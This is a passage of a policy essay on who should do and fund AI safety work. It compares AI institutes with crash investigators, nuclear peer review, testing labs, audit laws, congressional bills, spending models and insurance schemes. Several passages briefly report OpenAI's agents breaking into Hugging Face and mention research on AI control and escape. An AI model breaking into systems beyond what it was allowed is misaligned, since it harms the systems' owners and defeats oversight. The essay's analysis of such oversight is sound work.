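The earlier bodies were mostly stronger, because they either had legal powers or worked alongside somebody who did.

### Crash investigators and AI institutes

In June 1972, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The pilots managed to land, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, could have ordered the changes but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

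At the time, the NTSB was part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress soon made the NTSB a separate agency. The separation matters because investigators sometimes have to blame the regulator, which is hard to do if both have the same boss.

The NTSB can demand records and question witnesses, but it can't order anyone to change an aircraft. It publishes what it thinks caused an accident and what it recommends, and the Department of Transportation has to reply to those recommendations. Manufacturers help with the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but they don't write the conclusions. Courts can't use the board's report as evidence in damages suits, so companies have less to fear from being open with the board, and the public can still read the report.

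The UK AI Security Institute has much less power. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and was called the AI Safety Institute from its start in November 2023 until February 2025. It tests advanced models, often before their release, and does its own research. An opinion piece in Mint calls it the world's best-funded agency for this work, which should help it hire people who could otherwise work for a developer. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop them from releasing a model if it finds a serious fault.

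A body that can inspect companies only by invitation may hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses them. Even regulators with legal powers can come to depend on the companies they supervise, which economists call *capture*. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the approval work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The usual remedy is to give the regulator enough experts of its own and to have a separate body investigate accidents. The NTSB had played no part in approving the 737 MAX, and it criticised the approval's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a failure. Neither Britain nor the United States has a similar investigator for AI.

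### The American centre moves towards the White House

The American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for risks to national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

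That month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

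In November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gave a fuller account. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head. It had lost one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in August Congress began asking why.

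Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, so a warning from the centre might more quickly reach people able to act on it while the public hears less about it.

The centre already answered to the Commerce Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, so it was never independent in the way the NTSB is. The new reporting line mostly replaces one political superior with another. The bigger problem is that the White House is also trying to keep the United States ahead in AI, so an unfavourable test result could embarrass the people who receive it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split the two jobs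 in 1974.

Ending publication may do more damage than the change in who controls the centre. If the centre still published its results, outsiders could compare them with developers' claims and would notice if it went easy on a company. Without publication, they cannot tell whether political control has changed anything.

A testing body could borrow some protections from the NTSB, whose five members serve fixed terms, with no more than three from the same party. These protections aren't a guarantee, as President Trump removed a member in 2025 before his term had ended. A legal duty to publish results, with a delay for dangerous details, might protect a testing body better, because people would notice a missing report.

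### What nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. They did so largely out of self-interest, because another accident at any plant could have led the government to close them all.

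Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team, including engineers from other companies, to spend about two weeks at each plant watching how people work. The institute then grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but the heads of all the companies hear them at a private meeting, which is unpleasant for the one with the lowest grade. The industry's insurer also charges more for plants with poor grades.

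The institute can see far more than most government inspectors because the people on its teams run similar plants. But peer pressure has limits. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then complained to the company's board, and the two top executives soon left. Its criticism seems to have had more effect once the regulator showed it was willing to close a plant.

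AI's nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes advice on testing models and supports safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities they found in their models. This is useful, but it is a much weaker check than having engineers from each company spend two weeks inspecting and grading another company's work.

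AI companies share some of the nuclear operators' incentive, because one company's accident can cause problems for all of them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes industry-wide bills that members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But nuclear operators in 1979 mostly sold electricity in separate areas at prices set by regulators, so they lost little by teaching each other. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival's engineer who watched a model being trained would learn things worth a lot of money.

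An industry body might go easy on its own members. The nuclear institute's answer is that all its members could lose from one member's carelessness, an insurer acts on its grades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor. AI companies are only partly exposed to one another's carelessness. Insurers struggle to price failures that hit all their customers at once, and no American regulator has similar power over AI developers. For now, the Forum seems better suited to passing on warnings than to judging its members.

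### Who pays the tester?

In 1893, fire insurers sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the electrical wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. Electric light was spreading, and faulty wiring caused fires that insurers had to pay for. The next year, with their support, he opened a laboratory in Chicago that grew into Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote standards for electrical goods, tested samples and later inspected factories to check that the goods still matched the samples.

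Underwriters Laboratories (UL) couldn't ban anything, but insurers and local building inspectors came to look for its label, so manufacturers had a good reason to get it. Insurers paid for the first tests, and they lost money if the tests were too easy. Manufacturers later paid for their own tests, which gave UL a reason to be lenient, but it had so many customers that it could afford to lose any one of them.

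AI testers are in a weaker position. METR, a non-profit that began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023, measures what AI agents can do and whether they might escape human control. It depends on donations and doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations. That removes one conflict of interest, but METR still needs developers to give it access. The Associated Press points out that the large developers can limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them at all.

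Access matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's final result may look fine even when the agent made a mistake. Sayash Kapoor gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester might confirm that the booking is correct but miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. To catch it, the tester has to see every step. METR needed this kind of evidence to explain how about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and outsiders can't get a developer's internal records without the developer's help.

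Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. That would let them see about as much as an employee does. But a company can withdraw the access it grants, and it may be most tempted to when the evaluators find something serious.

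Independent groups can work on questions that companies neglect, as well as check the companies' own answers. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its developers. Redwood was already publishing research on this when Delaney and colleagues found none among the companies' papers.

### Audit laws

A company can't refuse an audit if the law requires one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed by California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Only the Illinois law requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). California's law makes large developers publish their safety plans and say to what extent they used outside evaluators, so a company can comply by saying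 it used none. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent auditors would work.

A compulsory audit can still be unreliable if the developer chooses the auditor. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of missing it. If a regulator picks one auditor at random, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer can try all five and publish only the best result, the model has a 67% chance of passing, because only one auditor has to miss the fault.

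The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Emissions are much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, so AI auditors would probably find it even easier to skew their findings to please a client.

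Self-dealing among auditors is therefore fairly easy to address. Somebody other than the developer should choose the auditor, and the auditor should send its results to a public body as well as to the company. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. However, the companies do the hiring themselves.

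The small number of developers makes the problem worse. An AI auditor with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left in anger, while an electrical testing laboratory with thousands of customers would lose little. Random assignment would help here too, because a company that disliked its auditor couldn't choose another.

### A genome project for AI safety

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Governments and a British charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid laboratories in several countries to do it. In 1996 the scientists agreed to put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours, which made the results a public good.

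A private company, Celera, entered the race in 1998 and planned to sell access to its data, which would have made the genome a club good. Until the public project sequenced the same genes and put them online, researchers had to pay or accept restrictions to use some of Celera's data. The economist Heidi Williams later estimated that these restrictions reduced further research and product development on the affected genes by about 20% to 30%. The public data replaced Celera's within a couple of years, so a temporary restriction on basic knowledge can hold back research and development even after the restriction ends.

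In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Coral proposed the Human Genome Project as a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, a comparison company leaders often make. For safety, this would mean a public laboratory with its own researchers and computing power, which would publish methods that any developer could use. It could work on problems that might take years to solve and whose solutions wouldn't improve any company's product.

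Congress is considering something more modest. In June 2026, the House science committee voted 29–0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. A pilot version, in place since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power and data, because supporters worry that advanced research might otherwise happen only inside large companies. The resource is more like a library than the genome project, since researchers bring their own questions and nobody is responsible for answering a particular one. This arrangement suits safety research better if that research is a summed good than if it is a best-shot good.

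A public laboratory's main weakness is that it may not have access to the most capable AI models, which belong to companies. The genome project didn't have this problem, because any volunteer could supply DNA. If safety problems appear only in the most capable models, the laboratory might spend years studying the wrong ones.

The laboratory could instead study models that anybody can download, which are only months behind the leading ones if Kapoor and Narayanan are right. Many faults probably carry over from one generation to the next, and researchers can take a downloaded model apart in ways no company would allow with its own. To study faults that don't carry over, the laboratory would have to get access from developers or train an equally capable model itself. Training one would be expensive and would add another competitor to the race.

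The genome project's rule of publishing DNA sequences overnight doesn't fully suit AI safety research either. Publishing a DNA sequence does little harm, but some safety methods also advance AI capabilities, and others could show criminals how to remove a model's safeguards. A public AI laboratory would need to withhold some results, and outsiders would need to check whether it had good reasons for doing so.

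### The bills before Congress

Three bills would change who does AI safety work in the United States. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the federal centre into law. The FRONTIER Act would require private audits. The American AI Security Act would assign the review of models before release to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
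|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Federal centre | Auditors with a government licence | NSA |
| Can a large developer refuse? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Only in an emergency | Yes, in most cases |
| Position in early December 2026 | Committee approved it in June | Lead Democrat is rewriting it | Two committees have it |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as drafted in June, would secure the centre's legal existence for five years but give it no power over developers. Companies would agree to tests voluntarily. The Commerce Secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term and could legally keep every test result private. So the bill wouldn't prevent the problems that the Associated Press reported.

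The draft also protects developers more than aviation law protects airlines. The centre couldn't publish a developer's information without its consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies would probably share more on those terms. But if the centre learned from a developer's own records that a model was dangerous, it might be unable to warn the public or help a regulator act. The NTSB gets companies to cooperate with a narrower promise, that its report won't count against them in a damages suit.

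The committee approved the bill unanimously. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit of 15 technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules. That limit could matter as much as any legal power, because a centre with few specialists would have to rely on developers to interpret their own models.

The FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, give it enough access to company materials and let it report to the federal centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditor would check whether the company kept to its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The second check is important because a company could otherwise pass the audit by following a weak plan. But the company would still pick the auditor, so the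 lesson from Gujarat applies.

Under this approach, an ordinary release would need no official approval. IAPP's *A view from DC* made this point about the June draft, which relied on private audits after training. But the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. Including development and internal use is sensible, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and a check just before release would have come too late.

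That is the main gap in the American AI Security Act, which the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. An executive order from June 2026 already allows similar access for up to 30 days, but only if the company agrees.

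If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies from endless delay, but it makes the review depend on the NSA having enough staff. Suppose the NSA had one team that needed 30 days for each model, so it could review about 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 new or substantially changed models that year, about eight would reach the public without a completed review.

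Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is probably right about weapons, because a tester who doesn't know which details of a biological weapon are secret can't tell whether a model has revealed any of them. But the NSA, as an intelligence agency, is used to keeping secrets and may want to use a model's hacking abilities itself, so Congress would need some way to check its reviews.

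Neither the centre bill nor the American AI Security Act appears to have had a vote in the full House by early December. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page tracking the centre bill, lists nothing after the committee vote on 25 June. Both bills will lapse if they haven't become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to add AI measures to the year-end defence bill, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, describes these as restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, not rules on testing.

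Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the June draft would have overridden, for three years, all state laws on developing models. The Illinois audit requirement would be more likely to survive under her version.

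But President Trump can veto any of these bills, and he has dismissed the AI industry's own calls for a slowdown. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with those numbers Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. He is most likely to sign the centre bill because it requires nothing of companies, but for the same reason it would change the least.

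### Which body for which job?

A public body should investigate accidents, with the power to demand records and no part in approving models. A developer has too much to lose from the findings, and a regulator may have to explain its own mistakes. Lau and colleagues report that a group of House members has formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to use its contacts in industry and government to assess the causes of incidents. That could be useful in the first few days, but a caucus can't make a company hand over its records.

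Governments are also best placed to test AI models for dangerous knowledge about weapons, since they hold the secrets that testers need. The UK institute shows that a public body can run these tests without being a regulator. But if it finds a serious danger, someone needs the power to stop the release, and only a government can compel a company that refuses.

Private auditors suit routine checks with clear standards, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept its agents isolated during them. UL could judge a lamp because it had written down what a safe lamp was. AI has few standards that clear, so it would be a mistake to ask auditors to certify that a model is "safe" in general.

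An industry body can pass on warnings faster than any of the others, since developers see new attacks on their models first. It could also run peer reviews of matters that reveal few commercial secrets, such as how companies respond to incidents. It shouldn't have the final say on whether its members' models are safe enough.

Public laboratories and groups such as Redwood are well suited to research on problems that no company has a reason to solve. They need computing power and some access to advanced models, but no authority over anyone. But getting developers to use a costly method once somebody has found it may take a law that binds them all.

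## How much should be spent, and who should pay?

AI safety is hard to price because its most valuable benefit is preventing disasters. Governments have the same problem with road safety, and deal with it by asking how much people would pay for a slightly lower chance of dying.

If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*, and American agencies use roughly that figure when they judge safety rules. Platypus Economics, a newsletter, applies it to airbags, which cost American car buyers about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life saved, so airbags are worth far more than they cost.

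*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year. Spread over the 10 or 20 years when the catastrophe might happen, that amount is $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or about 6% to 12% of GDP. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

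However, $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and money might remove only some of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending has diminishing returns:

risk that remains = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−kx)]

Here δ₀ is the chance of catastrophe if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could prevent, x is the amount spent, and k is how effective the spending is. In the central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is preventable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The model then gives an ideal budget of 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade.

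Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of the runs gave at least 1%. People usually cite the result as "at least 1% of GDP". Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion a year.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table shows how the ideal budget changes when Jones varies one assumption and keeps the rest at their central values.

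| Assumption | Lower value | Budget, % of GDP | Higher value | Budget, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of the risk that money could prevent | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Share of the preventable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

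The model multiplies the chance of catastrophe, the preventable share and the value of a life, so halving any of them has the same effect. In practice, the chance of catastrophe affects the answer most because it is the most uncertain. Informed guesses run from far below 1% to well above 10%, whereas few economists would put the value of an American life outside the range in the table. The preventable share matters second most, because nobody has data on that either.

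The percentages in the March 2025 version of the paper also fail a simple cost-benefit check. In the central case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point. That costs about $85,000 a person, and the reduction in risk is worth only $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Yet the model's ideal budget totals nearly 1.6 years' GDP over the decade. That is about $134,000 a person to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000.

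The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. In the model's calculation of what spending achieves, one unit of income is ten years' GDP, but in its valuation of a life, one unit is a single year's consumption. This makes safety spending look ten times as cost-effective as it should. With the units matched, the central case justifies spending nothing, and the 15.8% budget corresponds to a risk of 10% rather than 1%. A risk of 5%, the lower of the survey medians that Jones quotes, would justify about 8%.

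Jones's model almost always gives an ideal budget of either zero or more than 1% of GDP. A third of the runs gave zero, and fewer than 2% gave anything between zero and 1%. With matched units and the other central assumptions, the ideal budget is zero for a risk of 2.3% and above 1% of GDP for a risk of 2.6%. This happens because the first billion dollars in the model achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. In reality, the first billion would probably go to the most promising projects, so even a low risk could justify some spending.

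Jones takes the risk as given, but some economists doubt that it is high. Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a greedy AI far stronger than humans might have reasons to leave them alive and productive. If several such AIs competed, people could move away from the worst one. A single AI could take more in the long run by letting people keep some of what they made, as a sensible dictator does. The worst outcome would require that people could neither punish nor escape the AI, and that the AI cared little about the future.

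This is a reasonable challenge to the idea that misaligned AI would inevitably destroy humanity. But it depends on people continuing to make things the AI couldn't get more easily without them. It also doesn't apply to criminals who use AI to start a pandemic, and many people would call life under an AI dictator a catastrophe too.

It is more useful to ask what the next project has to achieve, which doesn't require an estimate of the total risk. Each of about 340 million Americans would pay $10 to cut the chance of everyone dying by one in a million, so by Samuelson's rule the cut is worth $3.4 billion. A $1 billion programme is therefore worth its cost if it lowers the chance by about three in ten million. That is a small reduction, which supports funding good projects that lack money. But nobody can measure a change that small, so funders would still have to rely on judgment about which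 projects are good.

### Whose computing power?

The main thing an AI company gives up to do more safety research may be computing power, which it could otherwise use to serve customers or train better models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion to the model of three racing companies described earlier, Gan (2026) asks which of those uses should be cut back to make room for safety research.

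The model has one company, which starts by using 50% of its computing power for research on making AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. As in the racing model, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If customers give up enough to raise the safety share to about 15%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, when knowledge can protect against more of the danger ahead, lowers it to 51% for the same loss to customers, equivalent to about two months of service.

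These results again depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, both about the 75% chance at full speed and about how quickly safety research works. If that chance is 25% instead, the same kind of plan cuts it to 14%. The model assumes in both cases that safety research is quite productive, so its results can't be used as evidence for that.

Who should give up computing power for safety work depends on how much of the company's research computing power customers could use once the research is done. Taking computing power from capability research gives safety work more time, but it also delays the day when the company finishes and can turn its research computers over to customers. If customers could use nearly all of that computing power, the delay would do more harm than taking some from customers now. If they couldn't, capability research should give up some of its share too.

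Computing power should also come from capability research if that research already uses more than about 64% of the company's total, because a small cut then causes little delay. At least 62% of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and at least 73% did in the first half of 2026. Both figures include free users and the company's own use of its models. They fall on either side of 64%, so a rule based on this model could have led to opposite decisions a year apart.

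### What people spend now

Announcements about safety money often mix cash with promises and free products, so the table separates them.

| Source | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Government budget |
| US testing centre | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Government budget |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Cash for research grants |
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million, from one call for proposals in 2025 | Cash for research grants |
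| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Announced grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Pledge with no timetable, shared with health research |
| Anthropic | Roughly $360 million in the first half of 2026 | Its own computing power, estimated |
| OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Glasswing | Up to $1.1 billion | Mostly credits for their own products |

The Alignment Project funds alignment research. The UK institute leads it, with support from other governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a grant-maker whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

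The first five rows add up to about $300 million. The total is imprecise because the amounts cover different periods and the UK institute's budget may include some of the Alignment Project's money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, roughly 2,400 times as much. Much of that pays for data centres that serve customers, so the ratio doesn't measure how these companies divide their research spending, but it shows that small safety budgets don't result from a lack of money in the industry.

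Companies disclose much less about their own safety spending. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft share prospectus gives no figure. Anthropic said elsewhere that safety used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, training, research and internal use cost the company at least an estimated $5.9 billion in the first half of the year. Six per cent of that is about $360 million, but this figure excludes salaries and assumes that the July week was typical.

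If five other developers each spent as much, the total would be about $4 billion a year, still less than 2% of Jones's $310 billion. Some researchers have called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, over four years, to a team working on the alignment of very capable AI, but it disbanded the team in less than a year.

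### Taxes and levies

Each way of raising more money puts the cost on different people.

| Method | Who bears the cost | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Gives developers no reason to be more careful |
| Fee or levy on developers | Developers, and their customers through higher prices | The regulator may come to depend on the companies |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers and their customers, then victims or taxpayers above the limit | Nobody can reliably price the largest risks |
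| Philanthropy | Donors, and taxpayers through tax relief | Donors choose the priorities, and their wealth may depend on AI companies |
| Quadratic matching | Contributors, and whoever provides the matching money | Companies can collude to get more of it |

General taxation suits work that protects everybody, including people who never use AI. Raising $1 billion would cost each American about $3. But a developer that releases a dangerous model pays no more than anyone else, and safety funding has to compete each year with hospitals and tax cuts, whose benefits voters can see.

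American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992. The fee for a full application was more than $4 million in 2025, and fees now cover most of the government's spending on drug reviews. The money lets the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers and decide faster. In return, the agency agreed to deadlines, and it negotiates the terms with the industry every five years. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

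An AI regulator could charge for tests in the same way, and a large developer could easily afford a $4 million fee. The lesson from drug regulation is that the companies paying the fee should not set the deadlines. A fee for each test would raise little money for research, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

Jones has suggested taxing the processors that run AI to fund safety research. A levy of 0.1% on the four companies' planned capital spending would raise $725 million, more than twice the $300 million in the table.

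A flat levy has a different weakness, which is that a careful company pays as much as a careless one. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the US government once charged nuclear operators for protection against large claims based on how much power each plant could produce. Operators therefore couldn't lower their fees by running a plant more safely. A flat levy can still pay for research, but something else has to make developers careful.

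### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Insurance could pay for the harm AI causes and also encourage safety, if insurers charged careless developers more. When nuclear power was new, insurers wouldn't cover a major accident, and companies wouldn't build plants without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, limits an operator's liability to the most insurance the industry can get. Today each large American reactor carries about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors share the excess, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

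In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. A developer would have to pay for a catastrophe even if it hadn't been negligent, and victims wouldn't have to work out which of several companies to sue. The law would cap the developer's liability well above what the company could pay by itself and require insurance up to that cap.

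Limiting liability could still make companies safer if they had to carry insurance, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. In the earlier example, a $1 trillion company could cause a $20 trillion disaster. If it had to insure itself for $5 trillion, victims would get more than if it faced unlimited liability without insurance. Requiring insurance also corrects for overconfidence. The companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now, based on an outsider's estimate of the risk. But compulsory insurance works only if somebody will sell such a large policy, and Trout doubts that limits far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

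Nuclear insurance shows how insurers can reduce risk as well as pay for losses. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. An industry mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures, requires its members to join the institute whose peer reviews were described earlier. Evidence from pollution insurance is mixed. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurance has tended to reduce rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks but has sometimes made small, frequent pollution worse.

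That paper therefore recommends compulsory cover only for AI catastrophes, preferably from one specialised insurer or a mutual. Competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research, because a rival can offer cheaper policies to customers whose risks the research has reduced. A single insurer keeps more of the benefit. (The author works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.)

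The main difficulty is setting the premium. If a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss, a fair annual premium would be $200 million before the insurer's costs. But if experts can say only that the chance is between 0.01% and 1%, the fair premium could be from $20 million to $2 billion. Insurers have priced some rare risks well, including nuclear accidents, but they were unprepared for terrorism in 2001 and pandemic closures in 2020. A mutual insurer owned by five or six AI developers would also have few premiums from which to pay a very large claim.

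Somebody else bears any loss above the limit. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the European system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country concerned adds at least €500 million, and a group of countries adds at least €300 million, for a total of at least €1.5 billion. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, roughly a hundred times as much.

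No insurer can pay for human extinction, since nobody would be left to make or settle a claim. For risks too large to insure, Trout wants developers to pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on how dangerous experts think it is. Developers know the most about their models but have a reason to understate the danger, so the government would survey many independent experts as well, and pay more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts call a risk high when the group expected only 10% to, those who said "high" get a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so in theory experts do best by answering honestly.

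The government would also ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. Each company could still raise its rivals' fees by reporting a high risk, but the companies could also agree to understate the danger. Even honest experts could be wrong, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. The fee would still be better than a flat levy if experts could tell which developers were more careful, even if they misjudged the overall level of risk.

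### When donors own AI shares

Philanthropists can move faster than governments and fund work that governments find embarrassing. But philanthropists can also change their minds, and their wealth increasingly comes from the companies whose products they want to make safer. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset, for example, is its stake in OpenAI, which was about a quarter of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

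Anthropic's planned stock-market listing could create another large source of money. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that its seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. The company is also giving about 847 million shares to a subsidiary set up for public benefit. At the assumed listing price of $74, those shares would be worth about $63 billion. They needn't go to AI safety, but 1% of them would be worth about twice the $300 million in the table.

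A fall in AI share prices could therefore shrink donations just as companies cut their own safety teams. The money wouldn't necessarily run out, since the subsidiary's shares would still be worth about $6 billion after a 90% fall. A more serious problem is that the most useful safety work might lower the share price. A charity that relies on these donors may hesitate to publish a damaging test result or campaign for a law that would delay new models. Donors could reduce this pressure by selling their shares early and putting the money into a fund they don't control.

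### Matching funds

Trout suggests spending the government's fees on safety research that developers help to choose. Companies would contribute to projects they found useful, and the government would add more money to those with broad support. The formula, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed for public goods in general, is called *quadratic funding*:

project's total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

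Here c₁ is the first contributor's payment, and the government pays the difference between the total and the contributions. Suppose companies give a project $10 million altogether.

| Contributions | Government adds | Project gets |
|---|---|---|
| One company gives $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Two give $5 million each | $10 million | $20 million |
| Five give $2 million each | $40 million | $50 million |
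| Ten give $1 million each | $90 million | $100 million |

If ten companies each give $1 million, the square root of each contribution, measured in millions, is 1. The ten roots add up to 10, and 10 squared is 100.

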